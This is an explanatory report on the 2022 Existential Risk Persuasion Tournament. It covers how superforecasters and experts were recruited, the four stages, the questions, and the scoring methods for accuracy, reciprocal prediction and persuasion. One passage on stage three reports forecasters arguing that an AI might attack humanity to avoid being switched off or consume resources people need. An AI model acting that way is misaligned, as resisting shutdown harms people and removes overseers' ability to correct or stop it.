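# The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: Design and Participants

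## Why was the tournament run, and who took part?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting tournament held online from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chance that humanity would suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2030, 2050 and 2100, from causes that included artificial intelligence, nuclear war and engineered diseases. They worked alone at first and later in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how to make predictions better, published the results in July 2023 in a report of about 750 pages, *Forecasting Existential Risks*. A much shorter version appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025.

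About half of the participants were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Those tournaments mostly asked political and economic questions with answers due within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. The rest were experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risks in general. Experts count as "domain experts" only on questions in their own field, so an AI researcher is a domain expert on AI and a non-domain expert on nuclear war. The distinction matters in practice, since one biologist later admitted that they had nothing to add on the AI questions and simply went along with everyone else.

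The organisers defined catastrophic risk as the chance that an event kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at the 2022 population. They defined extinction risk as the chance that humanity dies out or shrinks to fewer than 5,000 people. A war that left a million survivors would therefore count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

### The missing survey

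In 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's future. In a table, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years as 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. (Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes events that permanently ruin humanity's prospects but leave people alive.) Many writers cited the table, although it gave one person's judgements on several fields, most of them outside his own. COVID-19 spread in the same months, and some people then claimed to have predicted such a disaster.

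Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, recalled in an interview that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey of opinion on existential risks and could not find one (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). In the summer of 2021, they applied for a grant to run a large tournament that would produce one.

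Karger had found only scattered earlier estimates of existential risk, including a conference poll that people had answered in a hurry and some think-tank reports that each gave one person's estimate. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, had once looked for published probabilities of nuclear war and found only a handful, which referred to different kinds of nuclear exchange. Such figures are almost impossible to compare. Karger also found that writers used "AI risk" to mean anything from AI being a nuisance to AI killing everyone. The organisers therefore spent about six months writing detailed definitions, so that people who gave different probabilities would be disagreeing about the same event.

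Karger wanted something like the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' expectations of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. He told Rodriguez and Harris that politicians who debate the dangers of AI or engineered viruses assume the risks are large enough to matter, but seldom say how large. With a reference set of estimates, people could at least say whether their own were higher or lower and explain why, and later surveys could track how opinion changes.

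The project's second purpose was to find out whether anyone can forecast such things at all. Three months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Small probabilities add another difficulty. Karger pointed out in the interview that most research on forecasting comes from questions where the right answer lies between 20% and 80%, and nobody knows how well its lessons carry over to events with a chance of one in a thousand. The XPT was thus both a survey and a trial of untested methods, and the survey's results depend on those methods.

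### Organisers and money

Tetlock and Karger run FRI with Josh Rosenberg. Tetlock's earlier work in tournaments funded by the US government identified the first superforecasters, and Karger is a superforecaster himself. The organisers therefore had a professional connection to one of the two groups they were comparing.

The tournament was funded by the Musk Foundation, Elon Musk's charity, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them consider preventing human extinction a top priority. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder with close ties to the movement, paid for none of the tournament but later supported FRI. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, disclosed that Open Philanthropy had recommended in December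 2022 $6.3 million in grants for FRI's future research, and announced a further $75,000 prize for the XPT report. Open Philanthropy gave the prize because it considered the results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI, which is some reassurance to anyone who suspects that donors worried about extinction were paying for forecasts that shared their concern.

### The open call

In spring 2022, Tetlock's team began recruiting participants for the tournament under an earlier name. The sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described a contest in which specialists would team up with superforecasters and compete on accuracy and persuasiveness. A longer notice, aimed at effective altruists and with a deadline of 13 May, set out the terms. Participants would give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and receive between $2,000 and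 $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. Ten people who completed the entry questionnaire would also win $2,000 each, with better odds for those who did well on its test questions.

A participant who put in the minimum would have worked 36 to 48 hours and, at the bottom of the pay scale, earned $42 to $56 an hour. That might attract a graduate student, but a senior researcher at an AI company would probably need another reason to join.

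The notice invited anyone who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and encouraged people who doubted their qualifications to apply anyway. It carried an endorsement from the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders. The team also recruited more widely. It wrote to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments, and academic and company laboratories, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on.

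More than 500 people expressed interest in taking part. Two analysts independently sorted them by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled any disagreements after a group discussion. The organisers wanted each field's share of the experts to roughly match its share of the questions, so AI specialists were the largest group. Of the 80 experts they chose, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate.

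These numbers are small once the results are split by field. With 12 nuclear experts, the median forecast is the midpoint between the sixth and seventh answers, and Karger spoke of having only "10ish". The AI median is based on about 30 people's forecasts. The climate experts had no climate extinction question to answer as domain experts, because specialists had advised the organisers that climate change would do its harm too slowly to meet the five-year threshold.

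The experts also varied widely in seniority and in how much they had worked on existential risk. They included well-published AI researchers at leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists at think tanks. Of the experts, 44% reported more than 200 hours (about five working weeks) of direct work on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

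### Head counts and dropouts

The Forecasting Research Institute's publications differ on the size of the two groups. The 2023 report gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while two of the institute's forum posts, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Both versions add up to 169, the total also given in the institute's 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so the total doesn't show which version is correct.

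The tournament appears to have begun with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although some forum posts reverse these numbers. The five categories of expert, divided by field, had 32, 15, 12, 12 and 9 members, which sum to 80. The dropout rates also support these counts. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the 2023 report with the journal article, reproduces a footnote from the article saying that 111 people completed all four stages, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. Readers of the 2023 report have cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, which match starting groups of 89 and 80. The forum posts' numbers would give rates of 10% and 56%. Somebody at FRI evidently swapped the two numbers in a blurb, which later posts copied.

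| Group | Began | Finished | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 19% |
| Experts | 80 | 39 | 51% |
| All participants | 169 | 111 | 34% |

Losing a third of the participants over four months is unremarkable for a demanding volunteer project, but the imbalance is a problem. If every field lost experts at the same rate, only about 16 AI specialists and 6 nuclear specialists would have remained at the end. Participants who later wrote about the experience described how much effort it took and how their motivation faded. One who stayed to the end credited a sense of commitment, a belief in forecasting, and the money.

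Karger conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that the dropouts were "a big problem" for measuring whether people changed their minds, since half of the experts had left. He worried much less about the overall forecasts. Everyone who took part gave independent estimates at the start, the journal article keeps the dropouts' forecasts in the analyses where they are relevant, and those who stayed barely changed their forecasts. He also thought that the people who left would not have changed theirs much either. This is a guess, because they could just as easily have held their opinions more loosely than those who stayed for four months of debate. His main point doesn't depend on the guess, since an expert's first forecast still shows what that expert believed in June. For a later study of nuclear risk, FRI chose to survey about 100 experts and skip the months of online debate.

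### The public sample

FRI also wanted to compare the superforecasters and experts with ordinary people. It recruited several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer research surveys, and asked them the same existential risk questions. They are not counted among the 169 tournament participants, and they did not work in teams or spend months discussing the questions. Their first answers fell between those of the superforecasters and those of the experts. Karger and his colleagues then used the public sample to test how much the wording of a question changes the answer.

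### Whom the groups represent

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Critics quickly raised this, since the movement has well-developed views on extinction, especially from AI. Attendance is a crude measure of belief, because some people go once out of curiosity and others share all the movement's views but never go. Still, the largest effect the imbalance could have had can be calculated. The headline figures are medians. If every expert who had attended a meetup gave a higher estimate than every expert who had not, the median for all experts would sit at the 86th percentile of the non-attenders, because the middle person out of 100 would be the 50th of the 58 who had not attended. Among superforecasters, the median would move only to the 55th percentile. The true effect must be smaller because real opinions overlap,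 but a minority of 42% is large enough to shift the result.

Any sample of experts would have some selection bias, because people rarely build a career around a danger they consider negligible. One reader of the report described another selection effect, specific to the XPT. Joining a long forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but an odd use of several months for a working scientist, so the scientists who agreed may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The same reader took the experts' dropout rate as a sign that many had second thoughts. That is weak evidence, since busy people drop out for more ordinary reasons, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

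The selection of superforecasters has also drawn complaints. One participant wrote afterwards that they had apparently been classed as a superforecaster, "but I'm really not", and recalled a team-mate who believed humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another, with no academic post or forecasting record, heard of the tournament through a blog, got a place, answered the first round of questions and soon lost interest. Both accounts are anonymous, and the first writer was inferring how the organisers had classified people. One wrong label among the 89 superforecasters would shift the median by only half a place in the ranking. Many wrong labels would be a serious problem, but two anecdotes are too few to tell whether there were many. Even correctly labelled superforecasters have demonstrated their skill on questions that resolve within a year or two, and none has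 a track record on questions about 2100.

In an appendix to the 2023 report, Karger and his co-authors caution that the experts who signed up do not represent the experts in their fields. Karger was blunter in the interview, where he called the group a "convenience sample" and its recruitment "somewhat ad hoc". He also volunteered that the experts had closer links to effective altruism, and were perhaps younger, than most people would expect. He would prefer to sample from a defined list of perhaps 2,000 people. Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts similarly start with a known set of computer science authors, so readers can see which population the respondents came from and how many of those invited declined. No one can calculate a response rate for the XPT's experts, because no one knows how many people saw the call and ignored it.

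## What did participants do at each stage, and what were they asked?

The tournament had four stages. Participants made their first forecasts alone, discussed them in a team of only superforecasters or only experts, discussed them again in a team that mixed the two groups, and finally read what other teams had written. They could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the organisers asked for a written rationale each time. Everyone had to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

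### The four stages

Stage one began in mid-June 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, participants gave separate percentages for how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. Karger recalled that the definitions for an AI-caused catastrophe alone ran to about three pages. On long-run questions like the extinction one, participants also predicted what superforecasters and experts would answer, which the organisers needed for scoring. Participants could not yet see each other's forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the median superforecaster put the risk by 2100 at 0.5% and the median AI expert at 6%.

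In stage two, FRI put superforecasters and experts in separate teams. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI researcher might discuss AI with specialists in nuclear weapons and climate. Teams had about a dozen members, judging by one participant's recollection in the comments on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Team-mates could now read each other's forecasts and rationales, reply to them and revise their own. Another participant remembered that the organisers required some forum activity at this stage, but not after the two groups met.

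That meeting came in stage three, when FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. According to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), members debated again and then resubmitted individual forecasts. Each team also wrote a shared document called a wiki. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that a wiki had to set out the strongest argument for the team's median forecast, the arguments for plausible higher and lower forecasts, and the main remaining disagreements.

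Sceptics of AI extinction wrote in the wikis that killing everybody would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions of people in remote places. Worried forecasters replied that an AI might attack to avoid being switched off, or use up resources that people need to survive, and that it might only have to succeed once.

In stage four, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and wikis, and members could update their own forecasts one last time. Forecasting closed on 31 October. The superforecasters' median on AI extinction had fallen to 0.38% and the AI experts' to 3%. The gap between them had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' median had gone from about twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. The final superforecaster median covers 88 people, but only 72 superforecasters completed all four stages,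 so at least 16 of those forecasts must come from people who had stopped partway.

McCluskey, a participant who had signed up as a superforecaster, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. If that is right, people worked alone until about the beginning of August. Experts and superforecasters met late, when some had lost interest, and anyone who quit before then never debated with the other group.

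### How the design differs from Delphi

The usual way to get a forecast from a panel of experts is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert gives an independent estimate. A facilitator then shares an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts estimate again, often for several rounds. They never argue directly, so a famous or forceful member has less chance to sway the others.

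Like a Delphi study, the XPT began with independent estimates and let people revise them several times. But from stage two onwards, participants argued with each other directly, and the organisers paid them to be persuasive. Most people used usernames that did not reveal who they were, so a professor could not easily use their status to win an argument. Team-mates could still follow a username through weeks of comments and learn whose arguments to respect or ignore, which a Delphi summary prevents.

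Direct argument lets people correct each other's misunderstandings and raise issues that they wouldn't find in a table of medians. An expert who commented on McCluskey's account said they had persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions. McCluskey himself had put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at 0.01%. Then somebody pointed out that an alien invasion might count. He raised his estimate to 2% after the organisers eventually confirmed that it would, though this may not have made the forecast better.

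The disadvantage is social pressure, which the Delphi method is designed to reduce. By McCluskey's count, 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 other experts answered the AI extinction question. He suspected that being outnumbered put mild pressure on the AI experts to lower their estimates. The experts' median did fall by half, but either pressure or good arguments could have caused that, and the medians don't show which did.

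### The questions

Clancy and McCluskey both count 59 questions. Everyone had to answer those about the main risks, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Another 45 covered shorter-run developments that might be related to those risks, though only some would be resolved within two years and others, such as the future of democracy, ran for decades. FRI assigned each participant a random selection of these 45 and invited them to answer more. A few people answered all of them.

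In a later post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI counts 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes. FRI probably reached 172 by counting every date and sub-question separately. The AI extinction question would then count as three, and a question about whether seven named countries had biological weapons programmes would count as at least seven. The total of 172 is a little under three times the number of questions when each is counted once, about what one would expect if most questions had three dates.

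On AI, participants estimated when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers, how much the most expensive AI experiment would cost, and whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. They also estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, would declare that artificial general intelligence exists. If Bostrom made no clear statement, a panel of experts would guess what he would say. McCluskey thought this was close to a good question, but wondered how anyone would resolve it if an AI catastrophe had killed the experts.

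There were 14 biological questions, three of them compulsory. They covered attacks with biological weapons, deaths from malaria, new vaccines and leaks from laboratories. People may never agree on where an outbreak such as COVID-19 began, so leaks would be counted by probability. A panel would estimate the chance that each deadly outbreak came from a laboratory, and a 30% chance would count as 0.3 of a leak.

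The nuclear questions included the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, the chance of extinction from nuclear war, and shorter-term questions about nuclear weapons. On climate, participants forecast the growth of renewable energy and carbon capture. Some questions didn't belong to a single field. In a separate post on these, Williams describes one about whether world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years. Most teams thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of such a fall, so their answers depended heavily on their views about it.

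A forecast could depend more on a question's definitions than on any argument. Participants had to forecast how many humans would be born from 2023 onwards. FRI counted as human anyone who descended from the people of 2022 through an unbroken chain of live births, could have children with them, or would seem to most biology professors to belong to the genus *Homo*. McCluskey gave a 50% chance of 30 billion births under this definition. If he could have included the "transhuman" beings he regards as humanity's descendants, he would have answered something like 10 to the power of 50.

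The random assignment left some questions with very few answers from experts on their subject. Only 2 AI experts answered a question about the largest amount of computing power used in an AI experiment, alongside 33 superforecasters and 5 other experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI lacked the data to compare first and last forecasts on the shorter-run questions, and called this a flaw of the project. FRI therefore reported only the final forecasts for those questions.

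### What the organisers left out

FRI did not ask about catastrophe or extinction from climate change, partly because the damage would be slow and partly because climate experts said in pilot interviews that they would put the chance of extinction extremely low. The second reason is weak, since participants also gave extremely low estimates for asteroids and other natural disasters, and those estimates proved useful. Participants who feared climate change could still account for it in the separate question on extinction from any cause.

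The organisers also kept four questions out of the main tournament, covering catastrophe and extinction from engineered pathogens and from natural ones. Their funders worried about information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help somebody do harm. A participant explaining how a virus might kill everyone, for example, could end up writing instructions. FRI instead put these questions in surveys, where participants gave numbers without rationales. Williams makes clear that participants answered them both before and after the tournament, though Hadshar mentions only the postmortem survey.

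The main tournament included questions on whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, within five years. The table gives the median forecasts by 2100 that Williams reports.

| Outcome | Where FRI asked | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | Main tournament | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% | Main tournament | 3.63% | 8.14% |
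| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% | Surveys | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 10% | Surveys | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | Surveys | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | Surveys | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The survey figures are from after the tournament, when only 7 biorisk experts replied, half as many as at the start. Their 1% forecast for extinction from an engineered pathogen is therefore much less well supported than the AI experts' 3% for extinction from AI, which came from around 30 people who had months to read objections to it. The pathogen forecast was a quick survey response, so ranking the two risks by these numbers could be misleading.

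Teams could discuss the remaining questions openly. For natural pathogens, most started from how often a disease had killed more than 1% of humanity in the past, and commonly settled on a chance of 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Over the 78 years to 2100, the chance of at least one such disease is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^78, or about 21%, at the lower rate and about 24% at the higher. The final medians are far lower because most forecasters thought that vaccines, antibiotics and better health had reduced the risk below the historical rate. Others disputed the historical record itself, since nobody has good figures for epidemics many centuries ago.

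The restriction hampered the debate on engineered pathogens. One biology expert believed that advances in synthetic biology had opened up some "creative" ways of killing large numbers of people, but could not convince the superforecasters. The expert partly blamed the policy on information hazards, which could keep experts from sharing their best evidence. The superforecasters were in an awkward position too, since someone with no evidence might also claim to know something frightening that they couldn't share.

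### Percentages and odds

FRI's side experiment on the public raises a more basic doubt about all these numbers. FRI recruited several hundred college graduates through Prolific, mostly from Britain and the United States. Their median answers were a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. FRI then showed them a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked them to answer again as odds of "1 in X". The median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million and the median for all causes to 1 in 15 million.

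The estimate for AI had fallen from 2%, or 1 in 50, to a number 600,000 times smaller, with no new argument about AI in between. Many people apparently start with a feeling, such as "possible but very unlikely", and look for a number to match it. On a percentage scale, 1% or 2% looks small. Karger's example was Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

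FRI changed both the format and the list of examples, though readers have often described this as a test of odds against percentages. Karger attributes most of the effect to the examples. In a follow-up, FRI removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only that AI extinction was less likely than anything they had been shown. If so, 1 in 30 million is no more a considered estimate than 2% was. One reader suggested separating the two effects by showing one group very rare events in percentages and another group fairly common events in odds.

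An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, thought experts and superforecasters would not change their answers as much, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' answers lend this some support. They put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.0001% (one in a million) by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, so they were willing to use numbers far below 1%. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. If a new format cut the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. By September 2024, FRI had not tried the experiment on either group.

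### How the discussions went

Participants wrote more than five million words during the tournament, an average of about 30,000 each. Roughly a million of those words were about AI risk. FRI had research assistants read the text and summarise the main arguments, and Karger cautioned that the published summaries reflect what those readers took from it.

Three participants criticized their teams' discussions. One estimated that only a third of their team took part, at a level barely above that of ordinary internet users. The recruit who lost interest after the first round said that nobody on the team, themselves included, would start a conversation. A third participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited more than a week for comments and by then had forgotten their own reasoning. They found other people's notes hasty and hard to follow, and would have preferred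 teams of three to five.

Laird, who also took part, could not recall ever having a really good exchange of views in a written thread where people reply at different times. He kept wanting to set up a chat server and arrange calls. FRI never required calls, and Karger later regretted leaving the arguments so unstructured. He remembered experts who cited Toby Ord's estimates as their reason for a forecast, and superforecasters who answered that Ord was just one philosopher with an opinion. These exchanges went back and forth but made no progress. A short call with a moderator might at least have led them to discuss Ord's reasons.

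The number of questions made this worse. McCluskey thought the debate was spread too thinly over all 59, and would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He said that the discussions produced little more of value after a couple of weeks, and that other teams' wikis rarely contained anything important that his own team had missed. The website also hindered discussion. People had to click through many pages to find new comments, and often hid their forecasts from others by entering things in the wrong order. Another participant found it tedious to keep rewording the same general scepticism for each disaster, and felt that the long list of disasters encouraged people to take them seriously.

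These recollections come from a handful of people, and those with complaints may have been more likely to write. But Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, gave a similar account. He said some were "incredibly high quality", while others felt like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. He could not say what share were of each kind. He too now thinks FRI should have asked fewer questions.

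## How were accuracy and persuasion rewarded?

Nobody in 2022 could reward forecasters for accuracy on questions about 2100, and most participants will not live to see the answers. Questions about extinction also give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt and collects a fee only at the end of the quarter. If the firm fails, nobody will pay the fee, so the forecaster does best to put the risk at zero whatever they believe. A prize for forecasting human extinction would have the same flaw, since anyone alive to collect it would have done best by answering 0%.

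FRI used two reward systems. For dates up to 2030, it planned to compare forecasts with what happened. For later dates, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

### Forecasts for 2024 and 2030

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, FRI promised accuracy prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. Participants made their forecasts in the summer of 2022, so winners would wait about two years for the 2024 prizes and eight years for the 2030 prizes.

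Tournaments usually turn forecasts into scores with a "proper" scoring rule, a formula under which people expect their best score when they report what they really believe. In their plan of March 2022, Karger and colleagues discussed two such rules for existential risk tournaments. In both, f is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

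Logarithmic score = ln(f), from 0 (best) to minus infinity (worst)

Suppose someone believes an event has a 10% chance of happening. If they report 10%, their expected Brier score is 2 × (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.18. If they report 0% or 20%, it is 0.20, which is worse. For very unlikely events, honest reporting improves the expected score only slightly. Someone who believes the chance is 1% has an expected score of 0.0198 if they report 1% and 0.0200 if they report 0%.

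The logarithmic rule penalizes false certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who calls something impossible and then sees it happen scores minus infinity and can never recover. Karger and colleagues therefore recommended this rule for existential risks. They made the recommendation before the tournament began, so the XPT's final formula may have differed.

The organizers also considered a proposal to penalize underestimates more than overestimates, on the grounds that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They rejected it because it would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate risks. Policymakers can decide how much caution they want, but they need an undistorted forecast to start from.

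### Predicting other people's predictions

For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, so it asked participants to predict the superforecasters' and experts' answers as well as give their own. Once the answers were in, it could compare each prediction with the group's actual answers, without waiting until 2100. Closer predictions earned a higher score, as Hadshar explains.

The example below illustrates the method with two invented people, Maya and Tom. It uses squared distances, as the method's inventors recommended, and the final median forecasts for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts.

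| | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for AI experts | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10% | 1% | 4% | 1.38 |
| Tom | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1% | 4.01 |

Maya's error is (1 − 0.38)² + (4 − 3)² = 1.38, and Tom's is (0.3 − 0.38)² + (1 − 3)² = 4.01, so Maya scores better. Their own forecasts don't affect the score, so it doesn't matter that hers is far above both medians and Tom's is close to the superforecasters' median.

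The choice of scale matters a lot when probabilities are this small. If Tom had predicted 0.001% for the superforecasters, he would have been too low by a factor of 380 but added only 0.14 to his total. Maya's prediction of 1% was too high by a factor of less than three and added 0.38. Under a rule based on ratios, Maya's prediction would have scored better than Tom's.

### The earlier experiments

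The evidence for the method came mainly from two studies in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). The researchers compared each person's forecasts with those of another group, rather than asking for a separate prediction of what others would say.

In the first study, people on Prolific answered ten questions about the end of June 2021, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes worldwide. The analysis covered 1,284 people, who had been split at random into three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by coming closest to the real outcomes, and another competed for the same prizes by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

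On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people scored against reality, −0.52 for people scored against the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought plausible, people scored against reality did better than people scored against the panel (−0.61 versus −0.51), who still did better than the lottery group.

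This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder, but the conditions were more favorable than in the XPT. As Lehmann points out, participants may have assumed that the superforecasters' answers would be close to the truth. They were told that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, which encouraged this assumption. XPT participants had to predict the forecasts of two groups that disagreed, on questions that would resolve in decades instead of weeks.

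A later experiment by Atanasov and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, comes closer to the tournament in one respect because it concerned unlikely events. Rewarding people for matching a combination of other people's forecasts improved their accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did. But the researchers could check those forecasts against real outcomes, which nobody can yet do for forecasts about 2100.

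In the second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19. The policies included a mask mandate, school closures and a $20 billion vaccine prize. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close they came to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings).

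Agreement did not guarantee accuracy. In August 2020, the forecasters' median prediction for American COVID-19 deaths that year was about 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000.

### When does honesty pay?

Forecasters can do well under reciprocal scoring by agreeing on an answer, even a wrong one. In their 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If each expects the others to answer zero, none of them gains by doing the research.

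Two assumptions rule out the lazy solutions. The forecasters must know that at least one of them always works hard, and each must believe that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. The second is the more doubtful for existential risk, because people have studied the same arguments for years and still disagree.

The authors' formal model shows what happens when it fails. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, which grows with the prize. Their best answer is then:

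answer = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π)

If people regard their own evidence as an unbiased sample of the same truth that everyone else is sampling, they expect the others' average to equal their own estimate. The two terms are then the same, so their best answer is their honest estimate. But if someone puts a risk at 10%, expects the others to average 1%, and gives both aims equal weight, their best answer is 5.5%, which is neither their own estimate nor the average they expect.

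In the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, by about 15% on average. Several had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even when they might have thought it was wrong.

The XPT's design removes much of this pressure because participants could enter their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts. A participant who believed 10% could say so and still predict 0.38% for the superforecasters. But by Hadshar's description, the reciprocal score gave nobody a direct financial reason to make their own forecast for 2100 accurate. It rewarded participants for understanding what others thought, which might lead them to study the question properly or just to study the other participants. The accuracy of their own forecasts therefore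 depended largely on conscience and on wanting to look sensible to team-mates.

Private knowledge creates another difficulty. Lehmann describes a game in which two people win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, an expert who knows something important about a risk has no reason to use that knowledge when predicting the answers of people who don't have it.

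Karger and colleagues answer that large teams would probably find the information too. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For an XPT team of about a dozen, that chance is about 28%. The calculation also assumes that whoever finds the information shares it, but the XPT's policy on information hazards discouraged sharing for some of the biological questions.

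The worst outcome would be for participants to stop trying to tell the truth. Lehmann reports an experiment by Gao and colleagues on peer prediction, a related method, in which players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better. Participants paid a flat fee were more truthful. Cheating was unusually easy in that game because players had many rounds to practise and could see what each combination of answers would pay.

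Karger and colleagues anticipated these objections in their 2022 plan. They wanted to recruit people who valued their reputation for accuracy, keep team membership anonymous, and require visible contributions to the debate. They also accepted that agreement between teams might only reflect shared misconceptions. They thought researchers should treat reciprocal scores as imperfect stand-ins for accuracy and trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict real outcomes.

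That is a fair reply to the general charge of rewarding conformity. But according to the same plan, the method requires that neither team know the other's prior opinions. This is hard to reconcile with a tournament that put superforecasters and experts together and had them read each other's forecasts for weeks.

### Prizes for persuasion

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction", but its pay terms did not mention persuasiveness. Hadshar reports that good rationales could also win prizes.

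In the 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues proposed to measure a rationale by how much it improved its readers' forecasts:

persuasiveness = average of [(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²]

Here p is a reader's forecast before seeing the rationale, Δ is the change afterwards, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a reader moves from 40% to 60%. If the event happens, the writer gains 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. If it doesn't, the writer loses 0.20. A persuasive argument for a false conclusion would therefore score worse than one that changed no forecasts.

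Scoring forecasts against outcomes works for a question about 2024, but the outcome of a question about 2100 isn't known yet. The 2021 paper suggested having outside judges rate explanations for creativity, logic and factual accuracy, and the 2022 plan suggested having teams judge each other's explanations.

A bonus could also combine persuasion with reciprocal scoring by replacing y with a group's median forecast. Suppose a reader expects the AI experts' median to be 10%, then reads an expert's rationale and changes this to 4%. If the true median is 3%, the expert earns 0.07² − 0.01² = 0.0048. Such a bonus would reward people for explaining how their group thinks, whether or not the group is right. FRI may have combined the two differently.

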